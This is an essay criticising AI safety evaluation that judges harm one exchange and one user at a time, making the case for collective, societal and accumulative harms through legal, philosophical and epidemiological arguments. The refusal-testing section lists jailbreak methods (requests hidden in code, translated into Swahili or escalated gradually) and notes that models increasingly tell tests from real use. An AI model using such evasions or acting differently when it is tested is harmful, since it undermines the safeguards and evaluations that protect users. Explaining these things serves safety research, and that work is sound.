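# The critique of individual harm models in AI safety and the case for counting systemic effects

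## What it means to judge AI safety by harm to individual users

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Its concerns range from a chatbot that gives a sick person bad medical advice to a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Much of its recent work deals with general-purpose systems, especially large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and which people use through a chat window to write, plan, program and ask for advice. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of an assessment that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain.

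A common way to judge whether an AI system is safe is to examine a single exchange. A person asks, the model answers, and an evaluator judges whether the answer could hurt that person or help them hurt someone else. Critics from systems engineering, law, philosophy, and science and technology studies (the study of how technologies and societies shape one another) object that many harms do not take this form. They argue that some harms build up from many acceptable uses, and that others depend on what institutions do with the results. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about which harms belong to AI safety.

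### Harm, hazard, risk and externality

A harm is damage to something that matters, such as a person's health or savings, a right, a river or a working institution. Neither edition of the international report defines the word in its glossary. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated the severity of AI risks in ten areas of harm, including infrastructure, the environment and democratic norms as well as physical injury and financial loss.

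A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A chatbot's tendency to invent drug doses is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how often it happens, how many people follow the advice, and what the wrong dose does to them.

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the use that produced it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), includes the case of an AI note-taker that records a meeting. The person who switched it on gets the notes, but it also records colleagues who never chose to use it, and any privacy they lose is an externality.

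### Four narrowings

The individual model of harm is the assumption that a harm has an identifiable victim, a discrete event, and a cause traceable to one output or system. Few people defend it as a doctrine. It shows in four choices that an evaluator can make, often without remarking on them:

- **Victim.** The evaluator counts harm to the user and leaves out people who never touched the system.
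- **Object.** The evaluator assesses one output, or one model, and leaves out the whole body of uses and the organisations around them.
- **Period.** The evaluator looks at one exchange and stops when the conversation stops.
- **Cause.** The evaluator looks for a fault in the model and ignores how people and institutions respond to what it produces.

Of these four choices, the choice of victim matters most to user-centred safety, which means judging a system by whether its outputs harm the person using it. A test can also count harm to other people and keep the other three choices, as much current practice does.

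### From harmful outputs to misuse and malfunction

In the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) defined the safety of an AI system narrowly, as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Their examples of harmful outputs were giving dangerous information to users, serving nefarious purposes, and malfunctioning with serious consequences in high-stakes settings. Nefarious purposes usually have victims other than the user, so the definition is not limited to harm to users, but it does tie safety to outputs. In their chapter on technical safeguards, they acknowledged that people cannot always judge whether an output is harmful without knowing the context of its use, and that developers lack this context when they train a model to resist attacks.

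In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the definition of safety to being "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The new definition no longer mentions outputs, so it can cover systems that act as well as answer. But it limits the causes of harm to misuse and malfunctions more explicitly than the earlier wording did, even though the same report sorts risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The glossary defines systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes human behaviour, organisational practices or societal structures. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.) The report's chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy. Read literally, the definition would count a system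 as safe even if it contributed to every risk in that chapter.

The 2026 edition also made two smaller changes in the same direction. The 2025 glossary included social disruption and environmental damage among its examples of harm from a hazard, but the 2026 glossary lists only loss of life and injury. The writers also narrowed the report's scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as topics. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) noted that the new edition covers discrimination only briefly.

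The writers present the narrower scope as a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, and they still give systemic risks a chapter, so it would be unfair to infer that they think these matters unimportant. A glossary is weak evidence of what evaluators do in practice, but it does show which harms a reader will expect the word "safety" to cover. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, had already objected to the first edition, arguing that safety is a property of whole systems.

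### One exchange at a time

Tests are better evidence of how safety is judged in practice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) sort most safety evaluations into capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and propensity tests, which measure how it tends to behave, for instance whether it flatters or deceives. They argue that both kinds mostly examine isolated prompt-response pairs and leave out the interface, the setting and the pattern of use.

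In a refusal test, for example, the evaluator sends a request that the model ought to decline, such as one for instructions to make a bomb from household materials, and records whether the model complies. The evaluator then tries disguising the request. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues list several methods that have worked on earlier systems: hiding the request inside a piece of code to complete, translating it into Swahili, or starting with harmless questions about the history of explosives and gradually moving closer to the request. The last method extends the test from one answer to one conversation, but no further. The test does cover harm to people other than the user, since a bomb would injure third parties, but it is narrow in every other respect.

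### Which user?

Evaluators who consider the user usually consider only one, and the software encourages this. Chen and colleagues describe a "single-user assumption" throughout the design of assistants. The standard templates that format a conversation for a model give all human input a single role, "user". Developers train the model to produce a good reply to that user from one shared context. When they then tune it on people's preferences, they commonly collapse the feedback into one score, which cannot represent several people with different aims and authority. Although this assumption is about design and contains no theory of harm, an evaluator who works from transcripts in which everybody is "user" will have trouble noticing that an answer helped one person but harmed another.

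Chen and colleagues searched for research on what happens when other people become involved anyway. They found 58 studies and extracted 118 distinct "risk instances". In one, two people ran the same application in separate sessions on a cloud server, and the sessions shared a memory cache that did not distinguish between them. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the instances (27.1%) and had only proposed one for another 70. The review recorded no response for the remaining 16. The literature is young, and 30 of the 58 studies were preprints. The figures cannot show how common such harms are, because the reviewers included only studies that reported one.

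To be included, a study had to trace a connection from the assistant's operation, through a bystander, to an identifiable consequence. The reviewers excluded 65 papers at the full-text stage because they did not trace such a connection. The review therefore considers a much wider range of victims but the same kind of cause, and it would not have counted a harm that no study could trace to a particular assistant and a particular bystander.

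Kempermann and colleagues ask which users a model's advice might harm. They define "user welfare safety" as the degree to which a model's advice is safe for an individual who acts on it, given that individual's circumstances and vulnerabilities. They drew questions about health and personal finance from Reddit posts and put them to three leading models of 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advising wrote profiles of imaginary clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant several compounding problems, such as debt together with isolation and chronic illness. Another language model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without access to a profile and once with it.

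Without a client profile, the judge rated the answers "safe", at about 5. When it rated the same answers with the profile of a highly vulnerable client, the score fell to about 3, "somewhat unsafe". For clients with low vulnerability, the score stayed level or rose slightly. For moderately vulnerable clients, it fell by about a point on health questions and barely changed on finance questions.

Adding the kind of personal circumstances that real users might mention did not fully close the gap. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. They tested both the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to disclose.

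The size of the drop may be unreliable because the judge was a language model that the researchers did not validate at scale against human ratings. They acknowledge this and seem right to claim robustness only for the direction of the effect, which held for all three models in both domains.

*Safe for Whom?* is a serious improvement on testing for an average user who does not exist. Its finding that individual users' welfare is poorly tested also makes it hard to sustain a simple version of the critique, in which safety work puts those users above all else. But the paper still uses the individual model, since it judges one answer at a time by whether the advice harms the user. It extends only the time frame slightly, because the harm comes later, when somebody acts on what the model wrote.

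### Catastrophe without the user

The companies that build the most capable models also publish safety frameworks, which address much more than harm to users. Bengio and colleagues describe such a framework as a set of protocols, typically in if-then form: if a model reaches a specified threshold, the developer will take specified safety or security measures. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. That year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such weapons could kill people who had never used the models.

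Evaluators still keep other parts of the individual model. They test one model for one dangerous capability, and the typical scenario is an identifiable disaster that investigators could trace back to that model. Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), on the site Future of Being Human, examines the risks this approach leaves out. Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and inferred four filters that determine which risks stay in companies' own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

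Maynard's main example is persuasion, meaning the use of models to change what people believe. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked it as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Persuasion had its own scale from low to critical. The second version, in April 2025, removed it. By then OpenAI had defined the severe harms it wanted to prevent as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it judged that persuasion did not fit. It moved the risk to its usage policies and misuse investigations, where, as Maynard points out, it published no thresholds and did not commit in advance to any response. In May 2026 OpenAI again covered much of the same risk, now called "harmful manipulation", in a document written to meet new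 legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described its approach to the category as exploratory.

Maynard sees little sign that persuasion had suddenly become more probable in the meantime, but regulators had begun to influence the list. His paper is a preprint that he rewrote from a draft produced with Anthropic's model Fable 5, and the four filters are his interpretation. The additions and removals are easier to check because the companies' documents are dated and archived. A threshold of thousands of deaths could include deaths spread over time, which complicates any claim that such frameworks ignore accumulation. The harder requirement is to show in advance that one model's capability would cause that many deaths. This is difficult to show for persuasion, which may influence many people slightly over many conversations.

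### What the narrow model does well

Still, these narrow choices have practical advantages. An evaluator can send the same thousand requests to every new version of a model and compare the results, and another team can repeat the test. When a model fails, the transcript contains the exact request and answer, so the developer knows what to fix and cannot easily blame anyone else. Developers then train the model on the failures. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues cite one study in which a system blocked more than 95% of attacks after seeing a single example of the same kind of attack.

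The experiment in *Safe for Whom?* depended on the same advantage. The answer stayed fixed and only the judge's knowledge of the user changed, so the researchers could attribute the difference in scores to that knowledge. It is hard to imagine such a clean comparison for an effect on a labour market.

The tests have known weaknesses even as measures of harm to individual users. Trained models remain open to new attacks, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a good score may not carry over. These are reasons to build better tests of the same type, but the critics are concerned with cases in which the test works perfectly and the model rightly passes.

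### The job-application assistant

Suppose millions of people use an AI assistant to write job applications. Each applicant supplies true facts about her working life, and the assistant turns them into a clear, well-organised letter that she sends to an employer. The letter contains no lies or insults and reveals nobody's private information. An evaluator who reads the letters one at a time will find that each applicant is, if anything, better off. The assistant is also nowhere near a threshold for catastrophic harm.

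The employers, meanwhile, receive all the letters, from people competing for the same jobs. Can the assistant do harm through the letters together when no single letter harms anyone, and if so, is that a matter of safety?

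## Individual, collective and societal harm

Whether the letters can do harm together depends on what counts as harm. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark observe in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024) that writers on AI rarely define the word, and that those who do usually take their definition from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about which conduct a state may make criminal, Feinberg treated harm as the setting back of an interest. A person has an interest in anything whose condition makes her better or worse off, including her body, her mind and, in Feinberg's list, "a tolerable social and physical environment". On this view, an act harms her if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it.

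Feinberg also distinguished the ordinary sense of "harm", in which an earthquake or a plague can harm people, from the usual legal sense, in which only human beings can, alone or in groups and organisations, because only they can "invade" an interest. For criminal law he narrowed the word further, to setbacks that also violate somebody's rights. Some writers on AI have adopted his phrase "wrongful setback to an interest", but he developed it to answer a question about punishment, which makes it a slightly odd starting point for an engineer who wants to know what could go wrong.

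*Rights against Polluters* (Kernohan, 1995) explains that Feinberg called a harm accumulative when many people's actions together cause it and no one person's action would be enough to. One car does not emit enough exhaust to hurt anybody, but the exhaust from many cars can make the air unhealthy. Kernohan argues that the language of rights works well against a single polluter but fails when the pollution has many sources.

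Accumulative harm is a problem for the comparative test. Removing any one car from the road would not help anyone breathe more easily, so no driver seems to have made anyone worse off, yet people fall ill. Jedenheim Edling (2021), in *A new principle of plural harm*, discusses a related puzzle, overdetermination. If two poisoners each give a man a fatal dose, he would have died without either one of them, so neither dose alone made him worse off, but the two together did. Several philosophers have concluded that in such cases the plurality of events harms the victim. If they are right, many letters could together harm an applicant whom no single letter harms, though the victim would still be a particular person.

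### Smuha's three kinds of harm

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) also starts from the wrongful setback to an interest, and then asks whose interest it is. Her main example is a face recognition system that works badly for people of colour. If its use wrongly discriminates against a particular man, he suffers an individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of the harms to all the people of colour who pass through the system, even if they are strangers to one another.

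Smuha's third kind is societal harm. People of every colour, including those the cameras never scan, have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. She argues that this interest is different from a person's interest in not being discriminated against, and that the biased system harms it too.

She gives two more examples. Political campaigns can use AI to profile voters and manipulate them individually, which wrongs those voters and damages the election for everyone else. Public officials can rely on AI to help decide who gets welfare benefits or whom to investigate for tax fraud. If an official cannot judge whether the system has applied the law correctly, and has a backlog that discourages checking, nobody is really accountable for the decision. The claimant may suffer an individual harm, but the rule of law also suffers, and people who never deal with that office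 depend on it.

Smuha's practical complaint is that the law, and European Union law in particular, mostly waits for an injured individual to come forward. She gives three reasons why that person may never do so:

- She may not know that anything happened, because the system and its use are opaque (the "knowledge gap problem").
- She may know, but find the harm to herself too small to justify the cost of a legal challenge (the "threshold problem").
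- She may have consented, in exchange for a service she wanted, without knowing or caring what it would do to others (the "egocentrism problem").

Letting someone else complain on an affected person's behalf only partly helps. The EU's data protection law allows certain organisations to do this, but they must still show that somebody's individual right was infringed. Individual rights can sometimes serve wider interests, as in the 2019 *Urgenda* case, where campaigners used human rights law to make the Dutch state cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Smuha accepts this but doubts that individual rights will achieve such results reliably, and she looks to environmental law for remedies that don't require an injured complainant.

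These three problems do not prove that societal harm is a separate kind of harm. A man who never learns that a biased system rejected him has suffered an ordinary individual harm, but he has no remedy. Smuha needs a further argument to show that some harm would still be left out if everyone affected came forward.

### Is societal harm more than a sum?

Her argument has four steps:

1. A harm is a wrongful setback to an interest, so setbacks to different interests are different harms.
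2. Society has interests, for instance in equality, honest elections and the rule of law, that differ from each member's interest in how others treat her personally.
3. A use of AI can set back one of society's interests, and so affect people who were never subject to the system.
4. Therefore, adding up the harms to the people who were subject to the system leaves a harm out.

The first step of the argument follows from the definition. It is also hard to deny that AI could affect people who never interact with it, although there may be little evidence about any particular system. The dispute is over whether society has interests.

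Smuha's wording allows two readings of that claim. Sometimes she writes as if society itself held the interest, over and above its members, and in a footnote she refers to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who considered society an entity in its own right. At other times she writes that individuals share the interest, because each wants to live in an equal society. The second reading is easier to accept, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If each of us has an interest in living under fair institutions, then damage to those institutions harms each of us, and Feinberg had already included a tolerable social environment in his list of interests. Societal harm would then be a sum of individual harms after all, counted across everyone instead of only the people the system processed.

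Three imagined cases help show how much this matters. In each, one can set aside the harm to the people directly subject to the system and see what harm remains.

Suppose police software matches a blurred picture of a thief to the wrong man, and officers arrest him. He spends two nights in a cell and loses his job. If the software makes this mistake more often with dark-skinned people, it also causes collective harm and damages the public's interest in equal treatment. But without any of these false arrests, most of the damage to equality would disappear. Individual complaint also works fairly well here, because the man knows that the police arrested him, even if they don't tell him that software picked him out.

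Suppose an employer buys a tool to rank job applications, and the tool marks down women who took time off to raise children. Each woman it rejects gets the same email as the rejected men, so she has no way of knowing that she would have reached the interview if she had been a father. The bias shows only when someone compares the tool's decisions about many men and women with similar records. The harm is mostly collective in Smuha's sense, because it consists mainly of jobs lost by individual women. A little of the harm goes beyond those lost jobs, such as the discouragement of women who hear about the tool and never apply.

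In the third case, a campaign uses a language model to send millions of voters messages that play on their particular fears, and the public finds out. Perhaps the messages changed hardly any votes, but many people may still stop trusting the result, including people who received no message. This is the best case for Smuha because very little of the harm is direct harm to the recipients. But lost trust is not always a harm, since citizens are right to stop trusting officials who rig the count. People also lose faith in elections for many reasons unrelated to AI, so anyone who blames a model in a real election has to show that it contributed to the loss of trust.

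### What survives the reductionist reply

A reductionist will say that even lost trust must eventually make somebody's life worse to count as a harm. For example, the losing side's supporters may refuse to accept an election result and threaten election workers, or a government that half the country considers illegitimate may struggle to collect taxes or run a vaccination campaign. If nothing like this happened, and nobody had even the smaller misfortune of living under a government chosen unfairly, it is hard to say what the harm was. This view still leaves room for public harms. Feinberg (1987) described the purpose of criminal law, on the liberal view, as preventing "private and public harms and nuisances".

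The reductionist is probably right about value. A society cannot be in pain or lose its savings, and it seems strange to protect its interests when doing so benefits no past, present or future person. Requiring people to say whose life gets worse is also useful. Otherwise, a government could call criticism of its policies a harm to social harmony, and a company could call any regulation a harm to innovation.

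Even if all harm is harm to individuals, very little follows about how to find harms or what to do about them. Every death from air pollution is the death of one person, yet a doctor usually cannot say which of her patients died of it. Epidemiologists find those deaths by comparing populations. A biased hiring tool also harms individuals, but an investigator who interviewed them one by one might never discover that they were victims.

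Harm can also be difficult to attribute. Smuha discusses this as the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them clearly caused it. She finds the problem at three levels. Inside a hiring tool, components from different suppliers interact. Inside the firm that uses the tool, one person buys it, another sets the cut-off score and a third stops reading the applications below it. Across the labour market, many firms may use similar tools. Societal harms also tend to appear late, when they are harder to connect to any particular use.

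Remedies can fail even when the victim and the cause are both known. If one rejected woman finds out what happened, sues and wins, she receives compensation, but the tool goes on ranking everyone else unless the court also orders a change. When trust in elections is lost, it is unclear whom to compensate, or how much a voter should get for a doubtful result. Someone can therefore believe that only individuals matter and still think regulators should look at whole populations and act without waiting for a complaint. I suspect this is most of what Smuha needs, and it does not require society to have interests of its own.

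### Data about one person, facts about another

Smuha treats consent as one obstacle among three, but Viljoen, another legal scholar, gives a deeper reason why it fails. *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* distinguishes two relations that arise when a company collects data. The vertical relation is between the person and the company, and privacy law mostly governs this one through contracts, consent and rights over one's own data. The horizontal relation is between that person and everyone who resembles her or has some connection with her, because data about her also supports inferences about them.

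Genetic testing is Viljoen's clearest example. A woman who sends her saliva to 23andMe may give free and informed consent, but the result also reveals facts about her parents, siblings and children, who did not consent and for whom she has no authority to consent. Advertising works similarly among people who share only traits such as age and interests. A company learns how cat-loving millennials behave from those who let it track them, and uses what it learns to influence other cat-loving millennials.

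Viljoen sees the horizontal relation as the point of the business, since data that revealed nothing about anyone else would be worth much less. Calling the effect on these other people an externality would therefore be misleading, because the word suggests a side effect. Suppose the company behind the job-application assistant learns which career histories lead to interviews and sells employers a score based on that pattern. An applicant who has never used the assistant may then get a low score because her history resembles those of users who failed to get interviews. Giving every user perfect control over their own data would not help her.

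Viljoen also judges data collection by whether the use of the data creates or deepens relations of exploitation, domination or inequality. She sees truth in the common objections that companies take something valuable without paying or intrude on people's inner lives, but does not use them as her test. By her standard, some collection would be wrong even though people agreed to it. Collection could also be right without individual consent, for example if the data helps a state to serve its most vulnerable citizens. The claim that one person's data reveals facts about others is hard to dispute. But only people who already share much of her view of equality will find the test persuasive, and they would still have to decide, preferably by democratic means, which relations are unjust.

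### Disadvantage without a culprit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young went further from the individual model, using an example from housing. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums. An agent goes out of his way to help her find a flat nearer to her job, but the few flats near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a down payment for a car so that she can live further out, and finally finds a small flat. The landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there usually do. Sandy no longer has the money, and she faces homelessness.

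Young argues that Sandy's situation is neither her fault nor bad luck like being struck by lightning, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is a predictable result of how the city's markets and planning work. Yet nobody has broken a rule. She defines structural injustices as harms people suffer through "structural processes in which many people participate". Unlike the harm from car exhaust, these harms arise from participants doing different things from different positions, each taking as given the conditions that the others have helped to create. For example, professionals who want to live in the centre encourage investors, who finance developers, who buy buildings like Sandy's.

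Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. People who apply it look back for the agent whose action caused the harm. They treat the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, and finding one party guilty tends to clear the rest. Young wants to keep this model for landlords who discriminate or neglect their buildings, but she proposes political responsibility for the shortage as a whole. People share this responsibility because they take part in the process. It is forward-looking and carries no blame, and they meet it by working together to change the process. Young answers the objection that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything by arguing that people's responsibilities vary with their connection to the injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest in change.

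Young assumes that Sandy suffers an injustice but acknowledges that some readers will disagree. A libertarian might call the outcome sad but fair, because every transaction was voluntary. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), a retelling on the American Philosophical Association's blog, supports Young's view on the grounds that nobody should be so insecure in an affluent society where others benefit from the practices that led to her predicament. The same disagreement would arise over hiring. If employers responded to the flood of good letters by relying on personal recommendations, applicants without contacts would lose out, even if no applicant, employer or developer had acted badly. Calling that an injustice requires a judgment about what the applicants deserved, as well as evidence that it happened.

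### Harms and wrongs

Sandy's case doesn't fit Smuha's initial definition well. She has suffered a setback, but it doesn't count as a harm if "wrongful" means that somebody acted wrongly. Diberardino and colleagues argue that writers on AI run into this problem because they merge two ideas that Feinberg kept apart. Harming someone means setting back their interests, while wronging them means treating them unjustly, often by violating their rights. Many acts do both, but an act can do either without the other.

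In one example, a company's hiring algorithm unjustly rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a legally protected group. She disliked the company so much that she would have turned down an offer anyway, and she gladly takes a job at another company. She is no worse off, so on the comparative test the algorithm did not harm her, but the company still wronged her. In another example, an automated system that helps a company decide on layoffs justifiably selects an employee. Losing the job may harm him badly without wronging him.

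They name Smuha among those who conflate the two ideas. The charge is only partly fair, since Feinberg himself reserved the criminal law for setbacks that are also wrongs, and Smuha says openly that she uses "harm" in that sense. But her definition leaves out the dismissed employee, who may need help even though nobody mistreated him, and the applicant with the better job, whose complaint is sound even though she lost nothing. Feinberg thought harmless wrongs were rare, but they may be more common where a system makes thousands of decisions and many of the people it treats unfairly have other options.

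The distinction between harms and wrongs also affects what people owe one another. Someone who wrongs another person usually has a duty to stop and make amends, which is not always true of someone who harms them. Diberardino and colleagues therefore advise designers not to build a system if they can reasonably expect it to wrong people, and otherwise to reduce the harms they can foresee. Taken literally, the first half of this advice might rule out almost any hiring tool, since the results of each will probably be unjust to some applicants, as those of human recruiting are.

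Complaints about power lose the most force when people restate them as complaints about harm. Viljoen objects to the use of face images by Clearview AI, a company that develops products for law enforcement, because of the unequal relations it creates. Even if such a system never made a mistake and so caused no wrongful arrests, a city's residents could still object that the police were able to follow anyone anywhere and that nobody had voted to let them. If the residents had to express this as harm, they might say that the cameras made them anxious, and the police could reply with a survey in which most people felt fine. Greater accuracy would reduce wrongful arrests, but it would also give the police more of the power the residents object to.

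## Small risks across many people and repeated use

Uses of AI that look safe one at a time can add up to harm in at least three ways. A small risk can affect so many people that some will almost certainly be harmed. Separate contributions can be harmless until there are too many of them, as with car exhaust, which illustrates Feinberg's idea of accumulative harm. Repeated exchanges can gradually change one person, even if a reviewer would accept every answer. Evaluators can look for small risks by running more tests, but they have to measure the total to find a threshold and follow people for weeks or longer to find gradual change.

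### Low rates and large populations

Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users and harms 1 in 100,000 of them each week, or 12,000 people. Any one user could reasonably ignore a risk so small, and a reviewer who read a few hundred conversations would probably never see a harmful one.

Even a larger test can miss a rate of harm that would affect many people. Suppose evaluators run 10,000 test conversations and find nothing harmful. If each conversation independently has the same probability p of causing harm, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. But if each of the 1.2 billion users has one such conversation a week, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would harm 360,000 people a week.

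The figure of 360,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But if one conversation in 100,000 caused harm, about nine in ten tests of this size would still find none. Evaluators would need about 300,000 conversations without harm to rule out rates above one in 100,000 with the same confidence.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The evaluators drew their test conversations at random from the kinds that people really have. If they chose unusually hard cases instead, a clean result is more reassuring, provided they chose the right ones.
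- The tests are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one question provide much less information than 10,000 different questions.
- The evaluators can recognise every harm from the transcript.
- Each person has one conversation a week. If everybody had ten, each independently at the maximum rate, the ceiling would rise to almost 3.6 million people. It would be much lower if the same few people had most of the bad conversations.

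The totals also don't measure how serious each harm is or how much the assistant helps other people. Missing 12,000 cancers is much worse than wasting 12,000 afternoons. An assistant that misses some cancers may also help other people find theirs sooner.

### Many people at low risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In one of his examples, the risk of Down's syndrome was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for those aged 40 to 44. But the younger mothers had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%.

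A doctor can respond to such a pattern by finding and protecting the people at high risk, or by trying to lower everyone's risk. The second strategy can prevent more cases but leads to what Rose called the prevention paradox: a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have got home safely without it. Similarly, if a developer made an assistant slightly less flattering, hardly any users would notice a benefit, so few would ask for the change.

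Whether harm from AI follows this pattern is an empirical question. If 1% of users faced a risk 100 times as high as everyone else's, they would account for about half the cases, and protecting them would prevent much of the harm. Kempermann and colleagues took a step towards this first strategy by testing advice against the profiles of vulnerable clients. Rose thought the two strategies seldom compete, but he gave priority to controlling the causes that affect everyone.

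A cause can be hardest to find when nearly everyone is exposed to it. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic, because the two groups would differ only in susceptibility. If nearly everyone used similar assistants, investigators comparing users who came to harm with those who did not might likewise find only personal vulnerabilities. To detect the assistants' contribution, they would need to compare populations with different levels of use, or the same population at different times.

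Rose also warned that a small risk from a preventive measure can outweigh its small benefit to each person. In one large trial, a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although it caused a fatal complication in only about one person in 1,000 a year. Population strategies can be controversial even when they work. John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* mentions minimum alcohol prices and routine statin prescriptions. A safeguard that interrupts every user of an assistant also needs testing, because any harm it does will be repeated across a very large number of people.

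### Harm past a threshold

Some actions do no harm until their number passes a threshold. Suppose an employer can read 200 applications carefully for each job. If 200 or fewer arrive, each gets a fair reading, but if 1,000 arrive, the employer starts to skim. No single applicant could have prevented this by not applying, because 999 applications are also too many.

A thought experiment in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) extends the problem to contributions that are individually too small to notice. A thousand torturers each have one victim and turn a switch a thousand times, until the pain is severe. They then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims end up in the same severe pain, but as an article in the New Statesman explains, a prosecutor could no longer argue that each torturer had made one victim's life perceptibly worse.

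Almost everyone thinks these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly, but explaining why is harder. One explanation is that each of them does make the pain worse, by an amount too small to notice. Another is that they act wrongly because of what they do together. Parfit also imagined a single torturer who gives each victim one imperceptible shock when natural causes are about to supply the rest of the pain. He thought this man acts wrongly too, which suggests that acting as a group cannot be the whole explanation.

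The main objection is that the case is impossible as described. Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that if many small contributions together cause a noticeable harm, then some of them must trigger a noticeable change. If a victim's pain gets noticeably worse ten times over the thousand turns, then on average one turn in a hundred triggers a change. A torturer who turns the switch once for each of a thousand victims can therefore expect to cause about ten noticeable increases in pain, as many as when he tortured one victim from start to finish. He does not know which victims will feel the difference, but he has no reason to think he is harmless.

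Kagan's critics reply that there may be no exact point at which pain becomes noticeably worse, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. If so, no particular turn triggers the change. But if no turn left a victim worse off in any way, it is hard to see how a thousand turns could.

An applicant who wonders whether her one letter matters faces a version of this puzzle. The company behind the assistant has much less of an excuse, since it helps write millions of letters and their combined effect may be large. It is more like the supplier of all the buttons than like one torturer. The company could still argue that applicants would use a competitor's assistant if it withdrew its own. The same puzzle would then arise among companies, but with perhaps five contributors instead of millions, they could more easily agree on a common rule.

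### A history of acceptable answers

Repetition can also matter for one person. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges her distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited. Over many sessions, the assistant may keep endorsing the same interpretation and tailor its reassurance to the explanations she accepts, until she finds it harder to consider any other.

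The Trajectory Neglect thesis is that safety assessments underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because they prioritize vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. Accumulated effects could also contribute to a catastrophe, but the thesis does not depend on this. Its practical implication is that finding no unacceptable answer does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. Testing longer conversations does not fix the problem if the evaluator still judges only the last answer.

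Li and colleagues give three reasons why this kind of harm is hard to see. First, unlike a dangerous answer, a gradual loss of confidence or independence leaves no record to copy and inspect. Second, the harm is hard to attribute. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or they may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both. Third, the harm is hard to measure, because researchers must choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. An average can hide a group that did badly, but searching through many small groups can produce false findings.

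They also say that repetition does not prove harm. It can help someone learn, and studies of AI companions have reported momentary reductions in loneliness. An assessor therefore has to specify which change would be harmful and why. Their position paper presents no new data, and they use research on social media to suggest mechanisms to investigate, not to prove that chatbots have the same effects. Kempermann and colleagues observe that most safety evaluations examine isolated pairs of prompts and responses, which gives some support to the claim of neglect.

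*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that, over long use, a system can change a person's emotional responses so much that she no longer notices what she has stopped caring about. Asking her whether the system has harmed her would then not reveal the change. This also makes the claim hard to test, because her satisfaction would fit both a harmful change and a welcome one. The paper's example of accumulation is a recommendation system that showed more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content to a teenager who later died by suicide. The case is terrible, but it is not a clear example of acceptable outputs adding up to harm, because a moderator might have objected to many of the items individually.

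### How common are the warning signs?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

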